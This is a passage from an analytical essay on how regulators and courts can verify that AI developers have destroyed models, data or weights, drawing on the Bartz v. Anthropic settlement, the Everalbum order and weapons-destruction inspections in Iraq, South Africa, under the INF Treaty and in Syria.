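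*Bartz v. Anthropic* is the largest deletion case so far by dollar amount, but Anthropic has to destroy only books. Authors sued the company for downloading pirated books from two online collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, but that this did not excuse building a permanent library of pirated copies. The parties then settled for $1.5 billion.

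The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) between the authors and Anthropic requires the company to destroy the original pirated files "and any copies that originate from the torrented copies" within 30 days of final judgment. Anthropic may keep books that it scanned from paper. Anthropic itself certifies the destruction in writing to class counsel, the two law firms that represent the authors. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, is dated 20 July and also serves as the judgment, so the 30 days would have ended on 19 August.

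This certificate is formally weaker than Everalbum's, because the clause does not require Anthropic to swear to it, file it with the court or publish it. The authors' lawyers are private parties and cannot prosecute anyone. They can ask the judge to enforce the settlement, because the court kept that power, but they need a reason to suspect a breach, and the clause gives them no right to inspect Anthropic's storage. Once most of the money has gone out, the parties must file an accounting that describes any significant or recurring concerns authors raised, so an author who doubted the destruction could get that doubt on the record.

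Class counsel already had a fair idea of what Anthropic had downloaded before it promised to destroy anything, because they had gathered extensive evidence in the lawsuit and the parties had agreed on a list of 482,460 works. Regulators often lack this advantage. Copies of the downloaded books are harder to trace. A developer preparing books for training strips out page numbers, removes duplicates, cuts the text into tokens and mixes it with other material. Each step makes new files, each of which "originates" from the pirated copy, and only someone with good records of Anthropic's data processing could say where they all are.

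The strongest pressure on Anthropic to comply may come from another part of the deal. The authors gave up only claims about the past, and conduct after 25 August 2025 is open to new lawsuits. If Anthropic secretly kept the files and copied them again, the owners of the listed works could sue over the new copying. At the statutory minimum of $750 per work, that comes to

482,460 × $750 ≈ $362 million,

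and the maximum for wilful infringement is two hundred times higher. A company might risk a false letter to opposing lawyers more readily than that, provided it thought somebody could find out.

The settlement lets Anthropic keep its models. One author objected and asked for them to be deleted, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California overruled the objection because it went beyond the settlement. The court noted Anthropic's statement that no part of the two pirated collections was in the training data of "any of its commercially released large language models", which leaves out models that Anthropic trained but never released commercially. Because of this statement, the destruction clause can cover only the books. The authors have to accept it largely on the company's word, like other facts about the models' history.

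### Duties to keep what another order would destroy

The destruction clause in *Bartz* is subject to any existing legal duty to preserve evidence, and Anthropic probably has such a duty. The owners of 1,802 works validly opted out of the settlement and can therefore still sue. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* describes a suit in which one of them, Daniel Gilbert, accuses Anthropic of copying and storing pirated books. A defendant normally has to keep the material that a lawsuit is about, so Anthropic may have to keep some of the files it has promised to destroy, even though Gilbert is also asking for their destruction.

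The Everalbum order handled this problem better. It required the company to describe any material it kept and to swear a second statement once it was free to delete that material. The *Bartz* clause requires neither. Anthropic could truthfully certify that it had complied with the clause while still keeping part of the collection under a legal hold, and class counsel might not learn which part or for how long.

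A court can also impose such a duty without warning. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order came in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, who argued that users were erasing conversations that might show the model reproducing articles. OpenAI normally removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days. Until the duty ended in late September, a chat deleted from an ordinary account disappeared from the user's screen, but OpenAI kept it on a separate system for its lawyers, and the user could not tell that it had been preserved.

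That order concerned logs, but logs can also be used for distillation. If one court ordered a company to destroy a model and another ordered it to keep several months of the model's conversations, the company could obey both and still be able to train an imitation. A regulator that wants the capability removed should ask about legal holds before it accepts a certificate of destruction.

Developers may have reasons to keep old models. In November 2025 Anthropic pledged to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, for at least as long as the company exists. It cited users who value older models, research on past systems, and the possibility that models have interests of their own. The pledge means that Anthropic deliberately archives retired models instead of deleting them, though a lawful destruction order would override it. An archive helps a verifier because it is a known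 place to look and presumably has an index. But it is also another set of files, probably with backups, that the developer would have to include in its baseline declaration.

Destroying a model also deprives other people of evidence. Authors need the model to show that it memorised their books, and investigators need it to establish what a dangerous system could do. One compromise is for a neutral custodian to keep a single copy while the developer destroys the rest. The developer would then no longer have the model, which is often the order's only purpose, but the verifier would have to check the custodian too.

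### Is deleting the whole model out of proportion?

Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues in *The Deletion Remedy* that the loss from a deletion order can be far out of proportion to the wrong. Orders like Everalbum's require a company to destroy a model if unlawful data played any part in its training, even if that data neither improved the model nor caused continuing harm. A book of about 100,000 tokens is one part in a hundred million of a ten-trillion-token training set, but if the Everalbum definition were applied to that book, the company would still have to destroy the entire model. Wilf-Townsend would keep the remedy but have judges and agencies weigh how culpable the company was, how much hardship each side would suffer, and whether a narrower remedy would be enough.

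Defenders of the remedy answer that deleting the data alone leaves the company with most of what it gained. Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, argued in *Algorithms and Economic Justice* that companies should not profit from illegally collected data or from any algorithm they developed with it. In *Algorithmic Destruction*, the legal scholar Tiffany Li calls the imprint that data leaves in a trained model an "algorithmic shadow", which remains after the company has erased the data. Defenders also argue that the remedy deters violations, because a company that risks losing only the data has little to lose by taking it and training a model on it.

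Wilf-Townsend seems right about very large models, and judges and regulators may already be acting on the same view. The FTC's orders have mostly applied to products of modest size, and in *Bartz* the developer kept its models. But the narrower remedies are harder to verify. An outsider could conceivably check that a file is gone. If a court instead lets a developer keep the model and remove the influence of certain books, someone has to test whether the unlearning worked, which is a difficult technical problem. Retraining from scratch without the books falls somewhere between the two, because the verifier has to check the new training data and confirm that the developer destroyed the old weights.

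The proportionality of an order also affects how honest the company will be. A company told to delete a face-recognition model it was about to replace loses little and has little reason to lie. A developer ordered to destroy its best model over a small share of the training data would lose a lot of money and feel unfairly treated. It would be more tempted to keep a copy, so its signed statement that it had deleted the model would deserve less trust.

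### What a sworn statement proves

A company's certificate is evidence only to the extent that a company that had cheated would hesitate to sign it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 companies receive deletion orders and 20 of them would keep a copy if nothing stopped them. The threat of prosecution frightens ten of the 20 into deleting after all. Of the remaining ten, two cannot bring themselves to sign a lie, and eight sign it. The regulator receives 98 certificates, of which 90 are true:

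90 ÷ 98 ≈ 92 per cent

Without the threat of a penalty, 80 companies in 100 would have deleted their models, and with it 90 do. Reading the certificates then raises the regulator's confidence that a company deleted its model from 90 per cent to only 92, because nearly every company signs. The penalty is worth having because it leads more companies to delete their models before they sign. But a signed certificate is weak evidence about any particular company, so a regulator that needs to know whether that company cheated has to look for other evidence.

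A sworn statement is some evidence of erasure if the company's executives fear prison and its staff might talk. It would be stronger evidence if the orders required the signatory to say how the company erased the files, on which machines and on what date, because a liar would have to invent details that an investigator could compare with logs and invoices. The one-sentence confirmation in Paravision's report gives an investigator almost nothing to check.

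The certificates are weaker on identity because the company decides which of its models the order covers and does not have to explain its choice. The FTC could easily improve this by requiring a list of every affected model, with hashes and a summary of the training data, before the deletion deadline. The list could still be incomplete, but the company would be on record about which models were affected, and an engineer who knew of a missing one could report a specific omission. Good records also protect honest companies by helping them prove that they complied. Iraq spent years unable to prove that it had destroyed weapons in 1991 because it had done so without witnesses.

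Perjury law is badly suited to ensuring that no other copies remain. A person commits perjury by swearing to something they do not believe, so an executive who doesn't know about a backup in another building can swear in good faith that everything is gone. The less the company searches, the easier this is. The company would still be in breach of its order, but nobody could act on the breach unless the copy was found. Everalbum's order did not require a search. A better order would require the company to describe its search in the sworn statement, including who looked, which systems they covered and what customers and suppliers said when asked. Facebook asked Kogan for a list of recipients, but a whistleblower and several news organizations had to show that the data had survived.

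The orders hardly address whether a company can rebuild what it deleted. By May 2022, in a report confirming that it had destroyed the affected models, Paravision was describing its face recognition as among the highest-ranked in the world. It trained its current products on public datasets, photos of consenting employees and images bought abroad, which the order allowed. The FTC wanted to deny the company the benefit of data it had taken improperly, and did not object to face recognition itself. The order also let the company keep the photos of users who had kept their accounts open, but required their consent before it could train on them. Hardly anyone was likely to give that consent, since Everalbum had closed the Ever app in 2020. The consent requirement lasts as long as the order does, but a company could violate it by training a model on its own computers, and the FTC would probably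 find out only if someone inside the company reported it.

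## Weapons destroyed without witnesses in Iraq and South Africa

In the early 1990s, Iraq and South Africa both destroyed weapons before any inspector had listed them, and then had to convince outsiders that the weapons were gone. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, accepted South Africa's account within six months of hearing it. UN inspectors never accepted Iraq's account, although its central claim, that the weapons no longer existed, was true. A developer that deletes a model and reports it only afterwards would be in much the same position.

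### Iraq destroys its weapons in secret

After the Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and to let international inspectors supervise the destruction. Iraq declared some of its weapons and hid others. According to Iraqi officials, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, ordered his staff in early July to destroy much of what they had hidden.

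The fullest public account of what followed is *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), which UNMOVIC, the UN's second team of inspectors, finished two weeks before the American invasion. Iraqi officials told the inspectors that they had wanted to get rid of items that would "complicate matters and prolong the process", and that they had destroyed most of the paperwork too. They went further with biological weapons, converting the main production plant to look civilian and denying until July 1995 that the programme had ever existed.

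The secret destruction breached the resolution even where it did remove weapons. It also meant that the inspectors had to work out both how much Iraq had once owned and how much of that it had destroyed.

### Digging up the remains

The inspectors relied mainly on material accounting, which uses a simple balance:

produced − used − in stock = unexplained

Imports count as produced, and destroyed items count as used if somebody can prove the destruction. Iraq declared that it had imported 819 Scud missiles, and by 1997 the inspectors had accounted for 817 of them. But the count of used missiles depended partly on Iraq's word. Iraq said it had fired 14 of them as targets in an interception project, and UNMOVIC doubted that it would have used valuable working missiles that way.

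The inspectors dug at the sites to check that the weapons had been destroyed. They verified 43 to 45 of the 45 chemical and biological missile warheads that Iraq said it had destroyed in secret, though Iraq admitted adding nose cones to one site to make the numbers match. Elsewhere, Iraq had melted down engine parts, so nobody could count them.

The R-400, a bomb that Iraq filled with chemical or biological agents, gave inspectors the most trouble. In 1997 they excavated the firing range where Iraq said it had destroyed the biological ones, and found three intact bombs and fragments of about 20 more before unexploded munitions made it too dangerous to continue. Iraq resumed digging in February 2003 and within weeks had recovered eight complete bombs and 94 base plates. The plates were weak evidence that the biological bombs had been destroyed, because the chemical version had identical ones.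 Photographic evidence also showed biological R-400s at an airbase in October 1991, two months after Iraq said it had destroyed them all.

Iraq also said it had dumped 1.5 tonnes of the nerve agent VX in 1991. Soil samples contained the chemicals that VX breaks down into, but the inspectors could not tell how much Iraq had dumped. When Iraq offered a method for measuring the amount, UNMOVIC replied that it mainly wanted to know whether Iraq had learned to make VX pure enough to store. A developer that destroyed an early checkpoint in front of witnesses could raise a similar doubt, because it might still have a better one on another server.

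### Import records, growth media and interviews

Where there was nothing to dig up, the inspectors estimated how much Iraq could have made. Iraq declared 8,445 litres of anthrax. The inspectors calculated that it could have made 22,000 to 39,000 litres based on the capacity of its fermenters, or 15,000 to 25,000 litres based on the missing growth medium, the nutrient that bacteria feed on. These were upper limits, and Iraq may have made far less.

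UNMOVIC narrowed the range by combining evidence. It had information that Iraq held 7,000 litres more biological agent at the time of the war than it had declared. Two plants running for the first two weeks of January 1991 could have produced about that much anthrax. This would have required about 140 kilograms of yeast extract, and Iraq said that 167 kilograms had been lost or stolen.

The inspectors also asked for orders and reports from the time of the destruction. In *Aziz-Butler 3 August Talks*, a record of negotiations in 1998, the UN side was still requesting the 1991 directive on what to destroy and what to keep, and every report on how staff had carried it out. It also wanted an air force document that inspectors had found about a week earlier and Iraq had refused to hand over. When UNMOVIC finally obtained an air force record of chemical bombs used in the war with Iran, it listed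 6,526 fewer bombs than Iraq had claimed. Iraq replied that the officer who compiled it had lacked the files from three airbases.

Because the inspectors had so few documents, they turned to interviews. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, told the Security Council in March 2003 that interviews might replace the missing papers, in a speech published by the Acronym Institute. Iraq listed fewer than 132 experts for its whole chemical programme, while UNMOVIC had more than 325 on file for a single site. According to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*, the inspectors asked for 54 private interviews and got 14. Iraq eventually named scientists who had helped destroy anthrax, but the inspectors had to leave the country before they could question them.

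By March 2003 UNMOVIC's list of open questions included these:

| Item | Iraq's declaration | What remained unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Scud missiles | 819 imported | 2 missiles and about 50 warheads |
| R-400 bombs | 1,550 made | At least 300 to 350 |
| Mustard-gas artillery shells | About 70,000 filled | About 550 |
| VX | 1.5 tonnes made in 1990, then dumped | Its quality, and missing ingredients |
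| Anthrax | 8,445 litres, all used or destroyed | About 10,000 litres presumed to survive |

### What Hussein Kamel changed

Kamel defected to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq blamed him for the concealment and handed over boxes of research papers, plans and videotapes from his chicken farm. Over the next two years, Iraq rewrote its declarations on biological, chemical and missile work. The inspectors learned a great deal from the boxes, but the papers also raised new questions. One showed that Iraq's chemical weapons producer had about $2.2 million in credit with foreign companies at the end of 1988, so it might have received undeclared equipment.

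UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) records a three-hour meeting in Amman on 22 August between Kamel and Rolf Ekeus, who then led the UN inspections. Asia Times (2003) quotes Kamel as saying that he had ordered the destruction of all chemical weapons and that no missiles remained, but that Iraq still had the blueprints and moulds for making them. Ekeus later told the BBC that he had not believed Kamel, pointing out that Iraq had never proved the destruction of many of its biological weapons.

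Kamel was about as good a witness as anyone could hope for, because he had ordered the destruction and had since left Iraq. But according to Iraq, he had also organised the cover-up, so Ekeus had no good way to tell the true part of his testimony from a final deception.

### What had happened to the anthrax

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a CIA-led team, searched the country. Kerr's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* reports that the group's head, Charles Duelfer, told the US Senate in October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles after the 1991 war. The only chemical weapons the group found were a small number of old, abandoned munitions.

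The Iraq Survey Group also found out why the anthrax figures had never added up. Rihab Taha, who ran the main biological plant, told interrogators that her staff had moved some anthrax out of the plant in 1991, stored it near one of Saddam's palaces, deactivated it with chemicals and dumped it there. The site was within sight of the palace and among the barracks of his special guard. According to the group, they said they had kept quiet mainly because they were afraid to tell the regime. They kept denying that this anthrax had ever existed, The Washington Times (2005) reported, and US Secretary of State Colin Powell emphasized the threat from anthrax when he argued for war at the UN.

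UNMOVIC reasoned well up to the last step. It worked out that Iraq had made more anthrax than it declared and had moved some of it away from the plant. It thought Iraq was unlikely to have brought this anthrax back to destroy it just as inspectors were expected there, and concluded that the destruction Iraq described had probably not happened. From that it drew a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres had survived. In fact, Iraq had destroyed undeclared anthrax somewhere else. The gap in the accounts was good evidence that the declaration was false, but much weaker evidence that the weapons still existed. Some of the gap may never be explained, since the Survey Group thought that one three-ton batch was only part of what Iraq had failed to declare.

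### How the IAEA reconstructed South Africa's programme

South Africa had built six nuclear devices and made the core of a seventh when its government ended the programme in November 1989. In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk ordered the devices dismantled. Staff at Armscor, the state arms company, removed the highly enriched uranium, melted it down and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation, which had produced it. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and its inspection agreement with the IAEA took effect on 16 September, ten days after the last of the uranium was returned. The treaty required South Africa to declare its nuclear material but not its past weapons work, and de Klerk did not disclose the bombs until 24 March 1993.

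By then the IAEA had been checking the uranium for sixteen months. *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (IAEA, 1992) describes how the inspectors began with the pilot enrichment plant, which had produced all the bomb material. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant separates natural uranium into a small amount of product rich in uranium-235 and a large amount of depleted uranium, which contains less of it. The process destroys no uranium-235, so the total in the product and the depleted uranium should equal the amount fed into the plant.

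The calculation is very sensitive to measurement error. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant takes in 400 tonnes of natural uranium, and that its product contains 800 kilograms of uranium-235. Its records put the other 399 tonnes, the depleted part, at 0.50 per cent:

- In the feed: 400,000 kg × 0.71% = 2,840 kg
- In the product: 800 kg
- In the depleted uranium: 399,000 kg × 0.50% = 1,995 kg
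- Unexplained: 2,840 − 800 − 1,995 = 45 kg

The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb. The unexplained 45 kilograms exceeds that, but the amount falls to about 5 kilograms if the depleted uranium contained 0.51 per cent uranium-235.

South Africa's managers had measured the valuable product carefully and the nearly worthless depleted uranium loosely, and in 1992 the inspectors found an "apparent discrepancy". The inspectors went through thousands of operating records, including the plant's shutdown periods and technical reports on uranium lost to chemical reactions inside the equipment, and analysed samples of the uranium. Separately, they used the operating records, including electricity data from 1980 onwards, to check whether the plant could have made more bomb material than South Africa declared. Many records dated from the 1970s,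 although the rules required South Africa to keep them for only five years, the same limit as in the Everalbum order.

After de Klerk's announcement, the IAEA brought in nuclear weapons experts. According to *The Denuclearization of Africa* (IAEA, 1993), they audited every transfer of weapons-grade uranium between the two state companies and concluded that all of it had come back. They interviewed senior staff and visited the bomb factory, the storage vaults and an abandoned coal mine that had once held the first device. They also compared the identification numbers on surviving bomb parts with the logbook kept for each weapon. At the Kalahari test site, inspectors watched workers fill two test shafts with sand and reinforced concrete.

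The IAEA accepted some uncertainty. It did not publish the size of the remaining discrepancy and said only that the balance was consistent given the normal uncertainties in such records. South Africa had no records of the natural and depleted uranium in its experimental devices, or of how staff had dismantled the demonstration device. A second enrichment plant, built to make reactor fuel, still showed a discrepancy, which the IAEA left for later.

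### Why inspectors believed one account and not the other

Both governments destroyed documents. De Klerk ordered the destruction of the weapons papers on 17 March 1993, and staff finished six days later, the day before the announcement. *South Africa* (1993), a US government note written the following week, records South Africa's claim that it had destroyed all its weapons components, drawings and software. The claim was slightly overstated, and inspectors found the surviving parts useful.

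South Africa's uranium and the records of it survived, however, which was probably the largest difference between the cases. All the bombs depended on this scarce material, which came from one plant, and the government let inspectors weigh it. The IAEA was therefore mostly checking something that still existed, while Iraq had to prove that its anthrax was gone. Anyone with seed stock, growth medium and fermenters could make more anthrax, and the same equipment could make vaccines.

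South Africa also cooperated far more, giving the inspectors access to every place they asked to see, but it was not entirely open. In 1992 the inspectors followed a tip to the Kalahari site, where they were told that the air force used a metal building for storage and as a workshop. They correctly reported no evidence that anyone had tested a nuclear device there, but did not mention the two test shafts, which they seem to have learned of only after de Klerk's speech. Iraq, by contrast, had blocked inspectors at two sites, planted evidence and repeatedly revised its figures, so its later, more accurate statements carried little weight.

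Political interests also mattered, although they are harder to measure. De Klerk's government was trying to end South Africa's isolation, and few foreign governments had any reason to challenge its claim to have given up the bomb. Saddam wanted sanctions lifted, but Iran was his main reason for wanting these weapons, according to the Iraq Survey Group, so he may not have minded if Iran remained unsure whether he had them. The US government was inclined to interpret an unexplained quantity as a hidden weapon. A hostile power looking for a case against South Africa might have used the unpublished gap in its uranium accounts in the same way.

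### A model deleted before anyone has listed it

If a developer learns that one of its models breaks a new law and deletes the model before telling the regulator, the regulator would see the same empty drives whether the developer had acted in good faith or was hiding something.

Job logs, electricity bills and storage invoices could still show the regulator that a training run took place and roughly how large it was, much as plant records did for South Africa. But material accounting cannot show how many copies of a model there were. Uranium that goes into a bomb has to leave the store, whereas copying a file leaves the original in place, so the records set no upper limit on the number of copies produced. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes an AI counterpart to the itemised lists of nuclear material that states send to the IAEA. Its example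 lists chips, memory and storage units. These can be counted, as compute accounting requires, but a complete list of storage units does not show what was on them.

Physical remains would help even less than they did in Iraq. The fragments of a shredded drive show only that a drive was shredded, and are as uninformative as the base plates of the R-400 bombs. An overwritten drive leaves no fragments.

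A developer can avoid this problem by making the baseline declaration first and then deleting the files with the verifier present. States now usually eliminate weapons under treaties this way. A law can require this order by making it an offence to delete a model before declaring it, as Resolution 687 in effect did for Iraq's weapons. A developer that has already deleted the model should at least delete nothing more and keep the wiped drives, the transfer logs and the names of everyone who had access. It should also keep any fingerprint it took of the weights, which a verifier could use as the IAEA used the surviving bomb parts.

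The IAEA counted a component as destroyed if, among other things, nobody could reconstitute it faster or more cheaply than they could design or build a new one. A regulator could likewise count a model as destroyed only if restoring it from whatever the developer still has would cost at least as much as training it from scratch. A developer that deleted the final weights but kept a late checkpoint would fail this test.

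### Interviews, defectors and whistleblowers

People have exposed several secret weapons programmes that inspections had not found. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that defectors revealed the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, which violated a treaty that had no inspections. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group disclosed Iran's secret nuclear work, and IAEA inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations.

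Defectors can also mislead. Before the 2003 war, several governments told UNMOVIC that Iraq was making biological agents in trucks. The reports were reasonably consistent and some sources claimed to have helped design the vehicles, but UNMOVIC could not question any of them directly. One chemical engineer said that Iraq had built seven mobile units, and named the people involved and six locations. Despite this detail, the Iraq Survey Group (2004) later considered his reliability "highly questionable", and investigators found no such factories. The agreement between reports would have been stronger evidence if UNMOVIC had known that the sources were independent.

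Scher and Thiergart judge whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective for AI agreements, citing strong precedent and the wide range of claims they can check. The record supports these methods best where a witness gives inspectors something to look for, as Iran's opposition group did when it pointed to sites that the IAEA could visit. An engineer could similarly report a hidden checkpoint on a particular server, which a verifier could then inspect. An engineer's claim that every copy is gone would be harder to confirm, like Kamel's account, which was true but which he could not prove.

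Interviews after a deletion would therefore work best if they asked about specific events. A verifier could ask each engineer separately which drives they wiped, on what day, and with whom, then compare the answers with one another and with the logs. It should choose whom to interview from payroll and access records rather than the developer's own list, since Iraq's list left out more than half of its chemical weapons staff. It also needs to interview people in private and soon, before they leave the company or forget.

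Taha's silence points to a gap in the usual whistleblower programmes, which mainly protect people who report that an organisation has kept something it should have destroyed. Her staff had destroyed something and were afraid to say where. An AI engineer who wiped an undeclared copy in a panic, or in breach of a legal hold, would have a similar reason to keep quiet, and a verifier who later found traces of the copy could easily conclude that it still existed. A programme for AI developers should protect that engineer too.

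## Weapons destroyed under inspection: missiles and chemical arms

The Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 declared SS-20s on 11 May 1991, two months before Iraq began destroying weapons in secret. The SS-20 was a mobile missile that could carry three nuclear warheads 5,000 kilometres. American inspectors watched the destruction at the Kapustin Yar test range, and their team chief and a Soviet colonel signed the inspection report, according to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019). The report was credible because the two governments had by then spent three years checking each other's lists, bases and factories.

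### The INF Treaty, from lists to factory gates

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in December 1987. It took effect on 1 June 1988 and gave both sides three years to get rid of the missiles.

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union first exchanged data on the missiles and launchers each had owned on 1 November 1987, including their technical characteristics, the coordinates of every base and a diagram of each site. The treaty text, reprinted in the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, also required both sides to update this data when the treaty took effect and every six months afterwards. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* gives the number of missile systems eliminated as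 2,692.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range missiles listed, November 1987 | 689 | 826 |
| Shorter-range missiles listed, November 1987 | 170 | 926 |
| Sites open to inspection | 31 | 130 |
| Missile systems eliminated | 846 | 1,846 |

The final total is 81 higher than the total in the first lists, at least partly because the main totals left out missile types that a side had tested but never deployed, such as the Soviet SSC-X-4. The updates were therefore as important as the original lists.

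The treaty also required intermediate-range missiles to stay in listed areas, at listed support sites or in transit between them, and no transit could last more than 25 days. If an American satellite photographed an SS-20 anywhere else, the photograph showed a violation, whatever Moscow's explanation. The treaty also put the burden of proof on the owner for launch canisters, counting each one as a missile unless the owner could show that it was empty.

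Baseline inspections followed in July and August 1988. Teams of ten visited the listed sites and counted what was there. The counts confirmed the lists for those sites but could not rule out undeclared weapons elsewhere. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23s, a type the treaty banned by name. The Soviet Union had listed its own SS-23s in the data exchange, but not these. Moscow argued that it had transferred them before signing, so they were no longer its own to list. A developer could make the same argument about a copy of a model it had given to a customer.

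Before destroying missiles, a side had to give 30 days' notice of their number and type, the elimination site, and the base they would come from. It had to bring in whole units at a time, so that it could not hold back a few missiles from each regiment. The treaty's elimination protocol prescribed a method for each type. Workers burned or blew up rocket stages and crushed what remained, cut cruise missiles in half lengthwise, and sawed a section off the chassis of each launcher. In the first six months, each side could also destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them. Because negotiators had already defined what counted as destroyed, inspectors only had to confirm that the crew had completed the prescribed process.

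The protocol let the owner remove the nuclear warhead and guidance system before a missile was destroyed. The inspections therefore proved that the missiles were gone but revealed nothing about the warheads, whose designs neither side would show the other. A law with the same gap would require a developer to scrap the servers that ran a model but let it keep the weights.

Once a base was empty, the other side had 60 days to confirm in a close-out inspection that the missiles, their equipment and their special buildings were gone. If it did not inspect the base, the base still counted as eliminated. Each side could then return at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first and 10 times a year by the end, for a maximum of 185 visits over 13 years. Inspectors could visit only sites that were or had been on the lists. To monitor everywhere else, both governments depended on satellites and other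 intelligence, and the treaty forbade them to interfere with each other's satellites or hide things from them.

The last measure dealt with new production. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk, which had assembled the SS-20, could still build a permitted long-range missile with a stage that looked much like one of the SS-20's. The Americans therefore kept up to 30 inspectors at the gates of this factory, the one that worried them most, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. The inspectors checked every departing vehicle that was long enough to hold a banned missile, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. These checks proved only that those two factories were not shipping banned missiles.

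This work took a lot of people. Harahan reports early estimates that the American side alone would need up to 400 staff and more than $120 million a year. The treaty allowed more than 340 inspections in its first year. By comparison, the 35 countries in an earlier agreement on military exercises carried out five inspections in total in 1987.

The right to inspect under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a new ground-launched cruise missile of a banned range, which Russia denied. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, six months after the US gave notice of withdrawal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). The dispute was about a new missile, so it did not cast doubt on the destruction of the old ones. It is doubtful that inspections after 2001 would have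 caught the new missile, since the gate at Votkinsk was set up to detect a ballistic missile leaving that one plant.

### Chemical weapons: 72,304 tonnes in 26 years

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and now has 193 members. Each must declare the type, quantity and location of its chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks the declaration on site and then watches the weapons being destroyed.

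The Chemical Weapons Convention does not prescribe methods as the INF Treaty did. It defines destruction as a process that converts the chemicals in an "essentially irreversible way" into something unsuitable for weapons. States may choose the technology but may not dump the chemicals at sea, bury them or burn them in open pits. This definition suits a promise to destroy AI weights fairly well, because it depends on what somebody could do with the remains. But it leaves more for inspectors to judge than the INF protocol did, and a regulator would probably want to approve specific methods for each kind of storage.

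OPCW inspectors stay at a destruction plant as long as it operates. They count munitions against the declaration, monitor the process with cameras and instruments, and take samples. Sampling matters because a dishonest state could feed a harmless liquid into the incinerator and keep the nerve agent. A developer could similarly wipe a file with the right name but the wrong contents, so a verifier should recompute the hashes just before the wipe.

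On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed its last declared chemical weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, at a plant in Kentucky. That completed the destruction of all the stockpiles that members had declared, which totalled 72,304 tonnes from eight countries. The work took 26 years instead of the ten the Convention had allowed, because burning or neutralising old munitions safely is slow. Overwriting a drive takes hours, so inspectors could watch a deletion from start to finish at a tiny fraction of the cost. This is one of the few ways in which weights are easier to deal with than weapons.

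To address undeclared weapons, the Convention also lets any member demand a challenge inspection of another. The inspection can begin within 12 hours of notice, and the accused state cannot refuse it (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). No member has ever demanded one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that such rights tend to go unused when a great power backs the suspected violator. They propose that under an AI treaty an anomaly in computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. That seems sensible for hidden training, but a copy of a model that is only being stored would not cause an anomaly.

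### Syria's declared stock and its other one

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, weeks after rockets filled with sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, most of which other countries shipped out and destroyed. The inspection of what Syria declared was a complete success. The OPCW has verified the destruction of all the declared chemicals removed in 2014 and of all 27 declared production facilities.

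Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was false. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that inspectors had raised 26 issues with it since 2014 and resolved only seven. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. Inspectors knew early that the declaration was inconsistent, but they did not know where the missing weapons were or whether they still existed. Syria used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in 2017.

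This changed when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new authorities let inspectors in from March 2025 and gave them documents. Syria had declared 26 sites connected with chemical weapons, and the OPCW now had information on more than 100 others that might have been involved. By late May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 places and interviewed former weapons experts several times. They had also sampled decaying buried barrels, which contained two chemical warfare agents.

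The largest find came that month, when inspectors found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of records, at several undeclared sites near the northern coast and in central Syria. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reported that Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, said the discovery confirmed the organisation's assessment since 2014 that the old government had withheld information.

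Syria has started destroying chemical weapons again, this time ones missing from its original declaration. In July the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights, which it had suspended in 2021, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). In August OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 of the newly found bombs, as reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). On 23 November a Syrian minister announced that the country had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, according to Shatta's report for the Syrian state news agency, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

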